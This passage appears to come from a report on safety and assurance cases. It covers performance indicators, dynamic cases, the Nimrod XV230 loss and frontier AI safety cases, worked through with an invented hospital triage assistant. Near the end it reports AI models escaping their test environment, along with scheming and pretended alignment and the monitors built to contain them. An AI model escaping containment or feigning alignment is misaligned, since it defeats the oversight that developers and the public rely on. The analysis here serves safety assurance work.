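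### Indicators that test the case

The idea of attaching indicators to claims comes mainly from UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products. The current edition (UL, 2023), which is mainly about vehicles, defines a safety performance indicator as a metric that "uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim in a safety case". This means that the claim stands only while the metric stays on the right side of the threshold.

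Such an indicator can expose a fault in the case even when the system works as designed. Suppose the share of emergency calls rises from 5% to 8%. The assistant may be sorting every call correctly, but the author assumed 5% when working out how many people the remaining risk would affect, so those figures are now wrong. By contrast, the blog post *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) gives the example of how smoothly a car takes corners, which matters to passengers but is an ordinary performance measure unless a safety claim depends on it.

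Lagging indicators count harm or near misses after the event, while leading indicators give a warning beforehand. For the hospital, a lagging indicator would be the number of patients who reach an emergency department within a day of joining the routine queue, and a leading one would be the share of transcripts with gaps. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. The standard also recommends comparing predictions based on leading indicators with what the lagging ones later showed, so that engineers can correct the predictions.

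If an indicator crosses its threshold, the claim is false, but the claim can also be false while the indicator stays within it. A single bad event doesn't always cross the threshold. If a case allows one incident of some kind in 100 million kilometres, the first such incident may be the one it allowed for, and someone has to check the whole fleet's record to tell.

### How many calls it takes

The hospital has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose the new virus raises the assistant's rate of missed emergencies from 2 in 1,000, the limit in the top claim, to 5 in 1,000. In the first stage a miss is only a wrong suggestion, because a nurse chooses the queue. The panel of senior nurses judges every call that the nurse treated as an emergency and the assistant did not. (If both make the same mistake, this check won't reveal it.)

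At 250 emergency calls a month, the old rate produces one miss every two months and the new rate five misses every four months. Chance could easily hide that difference. When *m* misses are expected, the probability of exactly *k* is approximately:

> e^(−m) × m^k / k!

The hospital can use this formula to choose an alarm that would go off less than 5% of the time if the rate had not risen, and then work out how often the alarm would detect the rise.

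| Emergency calls | Time needed | Alarm goes off at | Chance of a false alarm | Chance of catching the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 month | 3 misses | 1.4% | 13% |
| 750 | 3 months | 5 misses | 1.9% | 32% |
| 1,500 | 6 months | 7 misses | 3.4% | 62% |
| 2,300 | 9 months | 9 misses | 4.5% | 81% |

A four in five chance of telling the rise from random variation therefore requires about 2,300 emergency calls, or 46,000 calls of all kinds. By then the first stage would be over and the vendor would have replaced the language model. Checking at all four points would catch the rise sooner on average, but the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 11%.

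In the second stage, the assistant would sort only about 25 emergency calls a month alone, so collecting 2,300 would take more than seven years. The hospital should therefore keep asking the assistant for suggestions on the calls that nurses still sort. Misses also become harder to find when no nurse speaks to the caller. At the limit, there would be two missed emergencies among roughly 17,000 calls outside the emergency queue, and a panel that picked calls at random would listen to more than 8,000 for each missed emergency it found. It would do better to start with callers who went to an emergency department soon afterwards.

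The stricter thresholds are for more disruptive decisions, and the hospital doesn't need proof to start a short investigation. It could have the officer look for a common cause whenever there are two misses in a month. At the old rate, that would happen by chance about once a year and waste about a day. At the new rate, it would happen in 36% of months, so there would be a 73% chance of an investigation within three months. If both callers turned out to have the virus, the officer would learn far more from that than from the count.

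Published examples tend to pass over this problem. To detect a 10% rise as reliably as in the last row of the table, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's fleet would need to drive enough to produce about 640 missed pedestrians. Denney and Pai's example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway, with a backup for when its camera-based guidance fails. The backup worked in 24 of 32 tests, and their indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 uses. A backup that performed exactly as well as in the tests would have a 47% chance of exceeding that limit in 10 uses.

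Denney and Pai then suppose that the backup fails 4 times in 10. Adding this to the test results lowers its estimated reliability from 75% to 71%. They also revise their estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. The estimated risk of leaving the side of the runway then rises by about half but stays in the same category on the risk chart. Tracking the ratio is a good way to notice practical drift that is too small to change the category. But even if the backup had not changed, there would still be a 22% chance of 4 or more failures in 10.

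### Safety cases that respond to data

In NASA's *New Tool for Developing Safety Assurance Cases* (2020), Ewen Denney, who works at a NASA research centre, acknowledged a common complaint about safety cases, that "you get it approved and then forget about it". Denney, Pai and Habli (2015) had already proposed connecting the case to operational data, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance*. Habli's slides on that work, *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, describe a loop in which engineers identify where the case is uncertain, monitor those points, analyse how the data affect their confidence, and respond.

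Some responses are rules that software can carry out. If air traffic becomes denser than was assumed in an argument, the software removes the branch that depended on that assumption. If confidence in a claim falls below a set level, the software creates an urgent task for an engineer to inspect the evidence. The second kind of rule is safer for the hospital because the software only flags the problem for a person to check.

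Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, tried a version of this with two colleagues in a driving simulator. Their software looks for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before use, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106. They turn these counts into belief in the claim, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1:

> belief = 2,334 / (2,334 + 106 + 2) = 0.956

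The extra 2 represents the uncertainty before the tests. If each new miss were only added to the count, one more would lower belief from 95.58% to 95.54%, too small a drop to alert anyone. Their rule therefore cuts belief immediately when the indicator crosses its threshold, and raises it gradually while there are no violations. They accept that this departs from ordinary Bayesian updating. The result works better as an alarm, but it should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

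There have been few trials outside simulators. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes work with industry on an aviation platform that used a neural network. Continuously updated measures were meant to help the safety observers on board. In *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a study of robots that work beside people, Buysse, Tloul and colleagues (2025) still found few practical applications. It is too early to say whether these cases prevent accidents.

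*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) called for research on when and how developers should update a case after release. Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases the same year. The approach better suits claims that developers can monitor while the system is in use. For example, a developer can count the users it detects getting past a safeguard each week, though others may go undetected. Monitoring doesn't provide similar data for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, so someone has to repeat the tests whenever people find better ways to use the model.

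### Continuous authorisation in US defence

US defence officials have tried to make authorisation continuous. An ordinary authorisation to operate covers particular software, people and processes for one mission, and using the same software for another mission requires a new authorisation. *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) traces attempts at reform to about 2013, when officials recognised that the assessments for these authorisations described a system at only one moment.

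Under a continuous authorisation, the official approves the way a team builds, tests and runs its software, so the team can release new versions without a new signature each time. For such an authorisation, a Pentagon memorandum of February 2022 requires continuous monitoring of the security controls, active defence against attackers, and an approved process for secure development.

Carroll concludes that authorisation is still a major obstacle in 2026 despite these and other reforms. He found no baseline figures on how long approvals take, so nobody can say how much the reforms have helped. Delay is also a safety problem. A former intelligence officer told Carroll that critical fixes were "sitting on the shelf" while they waited for approval.

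Carroll goes further and recommends AI systems that continuously attack the software to find its weaknesses. Officials could also set rules that automatically remove a system if its owners leave known weaknesses unrepaired. The hospital could use a continuous authorisation for security patches, but this would not suit a new language model well, because the model can pass every security check and still miss more emergencies than the old one.

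### The failures nobody foresaw

All these methods depend on somebody choosing what to measure. Ratiu and colleagues note, as an objection to their own argument, that in a complex system and a changing world, perhaps no set of indicators is enough to detect that the case has become invalid. If nobody at the hospital imagined that a virus would change how callers describe themselves, nobody would have set up an indicator for it.

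They propose monitoring the indicators. If a patient is harmed and no leading indicator had crossed its threshold, the set was inadequate and the hospital has to add to it. This sign appears only after someone has been harmed. They also suggest other warning signs, such as new alarms arriving before anyone has finished analysing the previous ones, or the same alarm returning after a remedy.

Habli's slides offer a different reply, which is that accidents are rarely total surprises. Somebody usually had the information beforehand, but it was hard to find or analyse, or had a low priority. If so, the hospital should make it easy for people to report things that don't fit any category. A nurse may notice within a week that several callers with the virus sounded calmer than they should have, long before anyone could see a problem in the count of misses.

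Measuring outcomes also helps, because an indicator for missed emergencies works even if nobody predicted the cause. But the worked example shows that such an indicator responds slowly. The hospital needs both kinds of indicator and the nurse's report, and even together they can miss a rare failure.

### When one incident is enough

Some claims allow no exceptions, so a single incident can defeat them without further tests to rule out chance. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities, for example, relies on the claim that the model cannot act outside the test environment. The Hugging Face break-in defeated that claim. OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had escaped their test environment, Axios reported.

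The incident also removed support for claims that depended on containment, such as the claim that testing an unreleased model exposes nobody outside the company to harm. It did not automatically defeat claims about other models, such as Astra, but a developer that tests several models in similar environments would have to check each one.

According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them, and expanded monitoring during a two-week pause in some training. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards. It had already extended the monitoring of Astra to training and evaluation, with a security team able to interrupt risky activity. OpenAI's response follows the right order for dealing with a confirmed defeater, which is to change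 the system and then collect new evidence before relying on the claim again.

It is harder to tell how much of this the incident caused. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had shown how urgent they were. A public register of defeaters would have let outsiders see which failure each change was meant to address.

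### Restriction, suspension and withdrawal

Once an indicator crosses its threshold, the owner first works out how this affects the assurance case. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy allow a rebuttal, for instance that other safeguards fully compensated, as long as it is written down. If there is no good rebuttal, somebody has to restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A restriction narrows what the system may do, a suspension stops it for a time, and a withdrawal ends the authorisation, so that the system can return only through a new decision.

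| Step | Who may order it at the hospital | How fast | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The clinical safety officer or the head nurse | The same day | Callers with a cough or fever go straight to a nurse |
| Suspension | Any nurse on duty | Within minutes, if nurses can take the calls | Nurses answer every call |
| Withdrawal | The medical director | Within five working days of the officer's report | The hospital removes the assistant and tells the vendor |

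Many people should be able to stop the assistant, but only the director should be able to restart it after a suspension. A needless stop in the first stage does very little harm, while a mistaken restart in a later stage could kill someone. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that human intervention gives limited protection if operators lack the information, time or authority to act. A nurse who has to reach a manager at three in the morning before stopping the assistant lacks the authority and may also lack the time.

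The size of the response should depend on the risk. In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, a set of slides for a certification meeting, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) suggest that if the risk has risen but is still below the target, the owner can improve the weak safeguard or accept the increase. If the risk is above the target, operation should generally stop. For vehicles, Ratiu and colleagues describe responses ranging from lowering speeds to avoiding certain areas to grounding the whole fleet. A larger fleet leaves less time to respond because more vehicles are exposed to the fault every hour. After a restriction, the author also has to add the new limit to the top claim so that the case still describes the actual service.

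Suddenly switching off the system can harm people who depend on it. Suppose that at a later stage the assistant is sorting all calls alone, the temporary nurses have left, and replacements need four hours to arrive. About 28 people will call in that time, and one or two of them will be emergencies. If the hospital switches the assistant off at once, all of them wait. If it leaves the assistant running with a miss rate of 5 in 1,000, the chance of missing an emergency in those four hours is less than 1%. If the assistant's performance is drifting slowly, the hospital should therefore keep it running until the nurses arrive. If the assistant has started to send every caller to the routine queue, the hospital should switch it off at once and have whoever is in the building answer the telephone.

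The hospital should make sure it can bring in enough nurses at short notice before it lets the assistant sort calls alone, and add this staffing requirement to the validity conditions. It should also rehearse suspending the assistant on a busy evening, since a rota doesn't show whether nurses will come in.

Stopping the assistant does not help patients it has already put in the wrong queue. Somebody would later have to go back through the calls since the drift began and ring the people most likely to be at risk. They should begin with callers who are still waiting, but they have to get through the rest quickly because the hospital deletes each recording after 30 days.

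## How assurance cases have failed, and whether they help

The hospital's precautions all depend on people doing the work the documents describe. The Royal Air Force's safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft had an author, an independent adviser and a customer who signed it. It listed the hazard that destroyed one of the aircraft, but nobody had dealt with that hazard.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

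On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 refuelled in mid-air during a mission over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew had a fire warning, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, and within minutes the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot duct in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression system and was inaccessible to the crew.

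*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, traced the danger to three design decisions: installing the duct in about 1969, adding a cooling pack in about 1979 and fitting permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The safety case was the best chance to notice their combined effect. It took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

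The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and a Ministry of Defence team did the third. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, explains how the case got past all three.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire caused by the hot duct, was both open and unclassified. For many hazards, the company had written little more than a recommendation for further work. At the handover meetings in 2004, it deliberately did not tell the customer how much was unfinished.

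QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting and signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project, also signed off without reading the reports carefully. The team then had to settle the outstanding hazards itself, and classed H73 as "Tolerable".

Haddon-Cave recalled that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon (*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, 2017). Nobody who flew or repaired the aircraft at its home base had helped to write the safety case, and very few of them knew it existed.

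Most people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it looked, because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the case began, and the RAF had started to use the aircraft more heavily in the late 1990s. In November 2004, before the case was finished, a hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. If the ministry had treated changes as the hospital does, it would have discounted much of the 30-year record.

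In a statement published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, BAE Systems apologised and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures.

Haddon-Cave made 90 recommendations. He wanted the ministry to keep safety cases but write them in-house, make them much shorter, and give the people who fly and maintain the aircraft a major role. He also wanted them renamed "risk cases", so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The ministry got a new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, in 2010, but Feakins and colleagues report that it considered risk cases and rejected them.

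An organisation can write its own case and still have an outsider review it. The hospital's staff can record that nurses let callers wait on busy evenings, which a consultant hired to write the case might never learn. An outside reviewer can then ask why the staff think that is safe.

### Signs of a bad case

Haddon-Cave listed a dozen faults common in military safety cases and recommended a list of seven traps by Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York. Many of these faults and traps are easy to look for. The right-hand column applies them to the invented hospital.

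| Sign | Where it occurred | A quick check |
|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work behind a signature | 40% of the Nimrod's hazards were open | Count the open entries in the register before reading anything else |
| Staff have never seen the case | The Nimrod's crews and engineers | Ask a night nurse what the case assumes about staffing |
| People signed without reading | QinetiQ | Ask each person who signed what they objected to |
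| Small hazards get as much space as fatal ones | Many military cases | Compare the pages on missed emergencies with the pages on lost recordings |
| The case describes the original design | Cases for ageing aircraft | Compare list A with what is running today |
| The author explains faults away | Kelly's "apologetic safety case" | Look for something that engineers changed because of the case |
| Auditors checked only the procedure | Many military cases | Ask the auditor which claim they tried to disprove |

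Some of these signs can have innocent explanations, and a case with none of them may still be wrong. The signs show whether people did the work, which is much easier to establish than whether the work was right. A big diagram doesn't show either, and Haddon-Cave, who had seen argument diagrams several yards long, warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

Few of these criticisms were new. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash began to report in 2001, the same year that work on the Nimrod case began. The inquiry had heard that railway companies had consultants write their safety cases, produced them mainly to satisfy the regulations, and used auditors who followed paper trails. A published list of faults evidently does little good unless somebody has to check a safety case for them before signing it.

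### Leveson's objection

Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the task itself is part of the problem. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to produce such an argument will look for evidence that supports it, and as Leveson points out in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, it is always possible to argue that something is safe. On this view, more effort may only produce a longer document. The team that wrote the Nimrod safety case had four years to do it and 30 years of flying to draw on.

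*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) argues that authors should also ask why a system may be unsafe, and that they can do this without new notations or software. They can search for defeaters or write counter-cases, for example. But an author who is sure that the system is safe can still search superficially. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a case free of confirmation bias.

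Another reply is that the author's bias matters less if someone else challenges the case. Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator who helped develop Britain's offshore safety case regime, makes this argument in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. Regulators in Britain and Australia examine offshore cases rigorously, and Wilkinson thinks they have had better pay and standing than American regulators. Wilkinson adds that detailed rules have the same weakness, because they imply that anyone who follows them will be safe.

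A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* works with up to a dozen professional assessors, most of whom deal with safety cases, and sees no systematic bias in their work. This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because colleagues find it hard to see a bias they share.

Challenge by outsiders is the stronger reply, since it doesn't require authors to overcome their own bias. But the Nimrod project's independent adviser, a separate company called QinetiQ, made no difference because it did not read the reports. The hospital therefore needs proof that its reviewer has examined the evidence, such as the request for the daily log that exposed the change of speech-to-text software.

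### Do assurance cases improve decisions?

Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objects that she gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support this. But those data do not show that safety cases worked either. The series Wilkinson cites starts in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, and ordinary injuries are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. The fall in reportable offshore accidents after Piper Alpha has the same problem.

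Disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases work. Suppose a country has one every 20 years, and safety cases halve that rate. Researchers would have to wait about 400 years to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, with less than a 5% chance of mistaking luck for an improvement.

So most of the evidence comes from asking people. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the view that Britain's safety case rules had improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views on safety culture were more mixed, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost. The review covered perceived benefits, so it cannot show how many accidents the rules prevented.

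*Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, discusses a later review that Rinehart and colleagues did for NASA in 2017. The review extracted seven claims about assurance cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and allocate responsibility better. It relied on interviews and on a literature that contained very little systematic research. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) observed that little was known even about what safety experts thought of the method.

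Habli, Alexander and Hawkins conclude that the empirical evidence for the value of safety cases is weak. They work at York, where one of the two main notations was developed, so they had reason to hope for a different answer. They also point out that the evidence for most other safety activities is weak. They think safety cases should be judged by whether they do more good than other uses of the same money, such as following a detailed standard.

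They sketch a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case with an explicit argument, a hazard log, and the documents that the DO-178C guideline requires. Researchers would use surveys, interviews and observation to assess how well the engineers understood the ways software failures contribute to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by the software over five years.

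Habli and his co-authors suggest a plausible result in which a more rigorous argument makes little difference to familiar software for wheel brakes but reduces incidents with software that taxis an unmanned aircraft. If so, AI systems might benefit more than most from an explicit argument. But companies are unlikely to pay to assure the same system three times, so the team expects researchers to learn more from observing single projects.

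Experiments with reviewers would be cheaper. Hobbs ran one on whether notation influences the structure of an argument, but a different structure does not necessarily lead to a better decision. To test decisions, researchers could give one group of reviewers a set of reports, give another the same reports with an argument that connects them, and plant a serious fault in both. If half of the first group and 70% of the second would notice the fault, the experiment would need about 93 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

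The best-supported benefit of an assurance case is therefore the modest one that writing it makes people examine their own system systematically. An organisation misses most of that benefit if it pays consultants to write the case after the design is finished. There is much less evidence that a finished case helps the person authorising the system tell whether it is safe.

The hospital can also collect a little evidence itself. Each time the case leads to a change, such as putting dropped calls in the emergency queue, the clinical safety officer could note whether the ordinary hazard log already contained the problem. If it nearly always did, the argument is adding little to the log.

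### How cases for frontier AI depart from safety practice

Critics sometimes complain that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. Habli and colleagues dismissed this as a false premise, but Habli later joined Feakins and Morgan in making a similar complaint about cases for frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues find that developers mostly argue a model is safe to release because tests of the finished model found nothing wrong. But an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests, such as those of a bird striking a propeller, are only one step in that process.

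A developer who keeps information about weapons out of the training data reduces a hazard that testing the finished model would only measure. Feakins and colleagues want the case to cover such choices, from before training until the model's retirement. They also object to separate cases for separate stages, such as a "pretraining safety case", because decisions at one stage affect the others.

They found faults in the arguments too. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining how the evidence supports it. Another paper implies that evidence about an organisation's culture matters only for less capable models. Feakins and colleagues think this evidence may matter more for the most capable ones. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case also wanted evidence about the organisation.

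Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That describes good practice, but even experienced engineers in an established industry fell far short of it in the Nimrod safety case.

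Their main argument is that AI developers justify safety cases by citing their use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and that this justification fails if developers abandon those industries' methods. The logic is sound, but it assumes that the methods work in those industries, and the evidence for that is weak. Their worked example, about weapons and about models that only pretend to share their developers' aims, uses published research as evidence. It illustrates a fuller argument but doesn't show that developers would catch more problems by making one.

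Bloomfield and Rushby fear that AI assurance may deal with the wrong risks, use methods too weak for the risks it does deal with, or fail to explain its claims to the public. Aviation gives them a reason to worry most about the first of these. They report that accidents to modern aircraft have come from faults in the safety requirements, never from a failure to check the system against them. Before the two fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, engineers had not dealt with what a single faulty sensor could do.

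Both parts are difficult with a language model. Nobody can check learned behaviour the way engineers check flight software, and the developer doesn't know where customers will use the model, so the customer has to work out the hazards. The hospital's security filter met its requirement, but nobody had written a requirement about distressed callers.

Bloomfield and Rushby also thought that governments were concentrating on malicious users of powerful future systems and neglecting the harm that mediocre AI can do even when nobody uses it maliciously. In 2024, the company and national frameworks they had examined relied on adjusting the model itself and did not mention separate guards around it. They compared this to "the fox guarding the henhouse". Developers have since added such guards, for example the monitor that OpenAI released with Astra.

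### Cases that read well and that nobody understands

The Nimrod case took people nearly four years to produce without AI. A language model can write a hundred consistent pages in an afternoon, so readers can now tell very little from a case's length and polish about how much work went into it. Barrett and colleagues warn that documents written with AI may look coherent even though no person understands them.

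They call one form of this "pathological coherence", in which a case is consistent because somebody left out whatever did not fit. Organisational myths and over-polished safety cases can both have this quality. A reviewer can ask whether the author has glossed over experts' disagreements, or has admitted a doubt in one chapter and ignored it in the conclusion. It is also a bad sign if every surprising result fits the argument.

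*Probative Blindness* describes a related failure, in which an organisation puts great effort into safety work while its beliefs about safety diverge from reality. This can happen when the work produces evidence with a likelihood ratio of one. If people would have signed the Nimrod case whatever was in it, their signatures were as likely for a dangerous aircraft as for a safe one, and so were worthless as evidence.

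Barrett and colleagues tried out a remedy but did not measure how common hollow cases are. Besides the Personal Understanding Statement for the decision-maker, they propose simple tests, such as having someone defend the case without help from AI or respond to a plausible AI-written passage that contains a logical flaw.

If the hospital's clinical safety officer had asked a language model to draft the case from the vendor's documents, a likely fault would be citing a real test report that does not support the claim beside it. The reviewer could pick claims at random and read the evidence cited for each. If one reference in ten is faulty in this way, checking 10 gives a 65% chance of finding at least one, and checking 30 raises that to 96%. The reviewer could then ask the officer what would make each of those claims false. If the officer has to ask the model, someone at the hospital needs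 to work through that part of the case again before the director relies on it.
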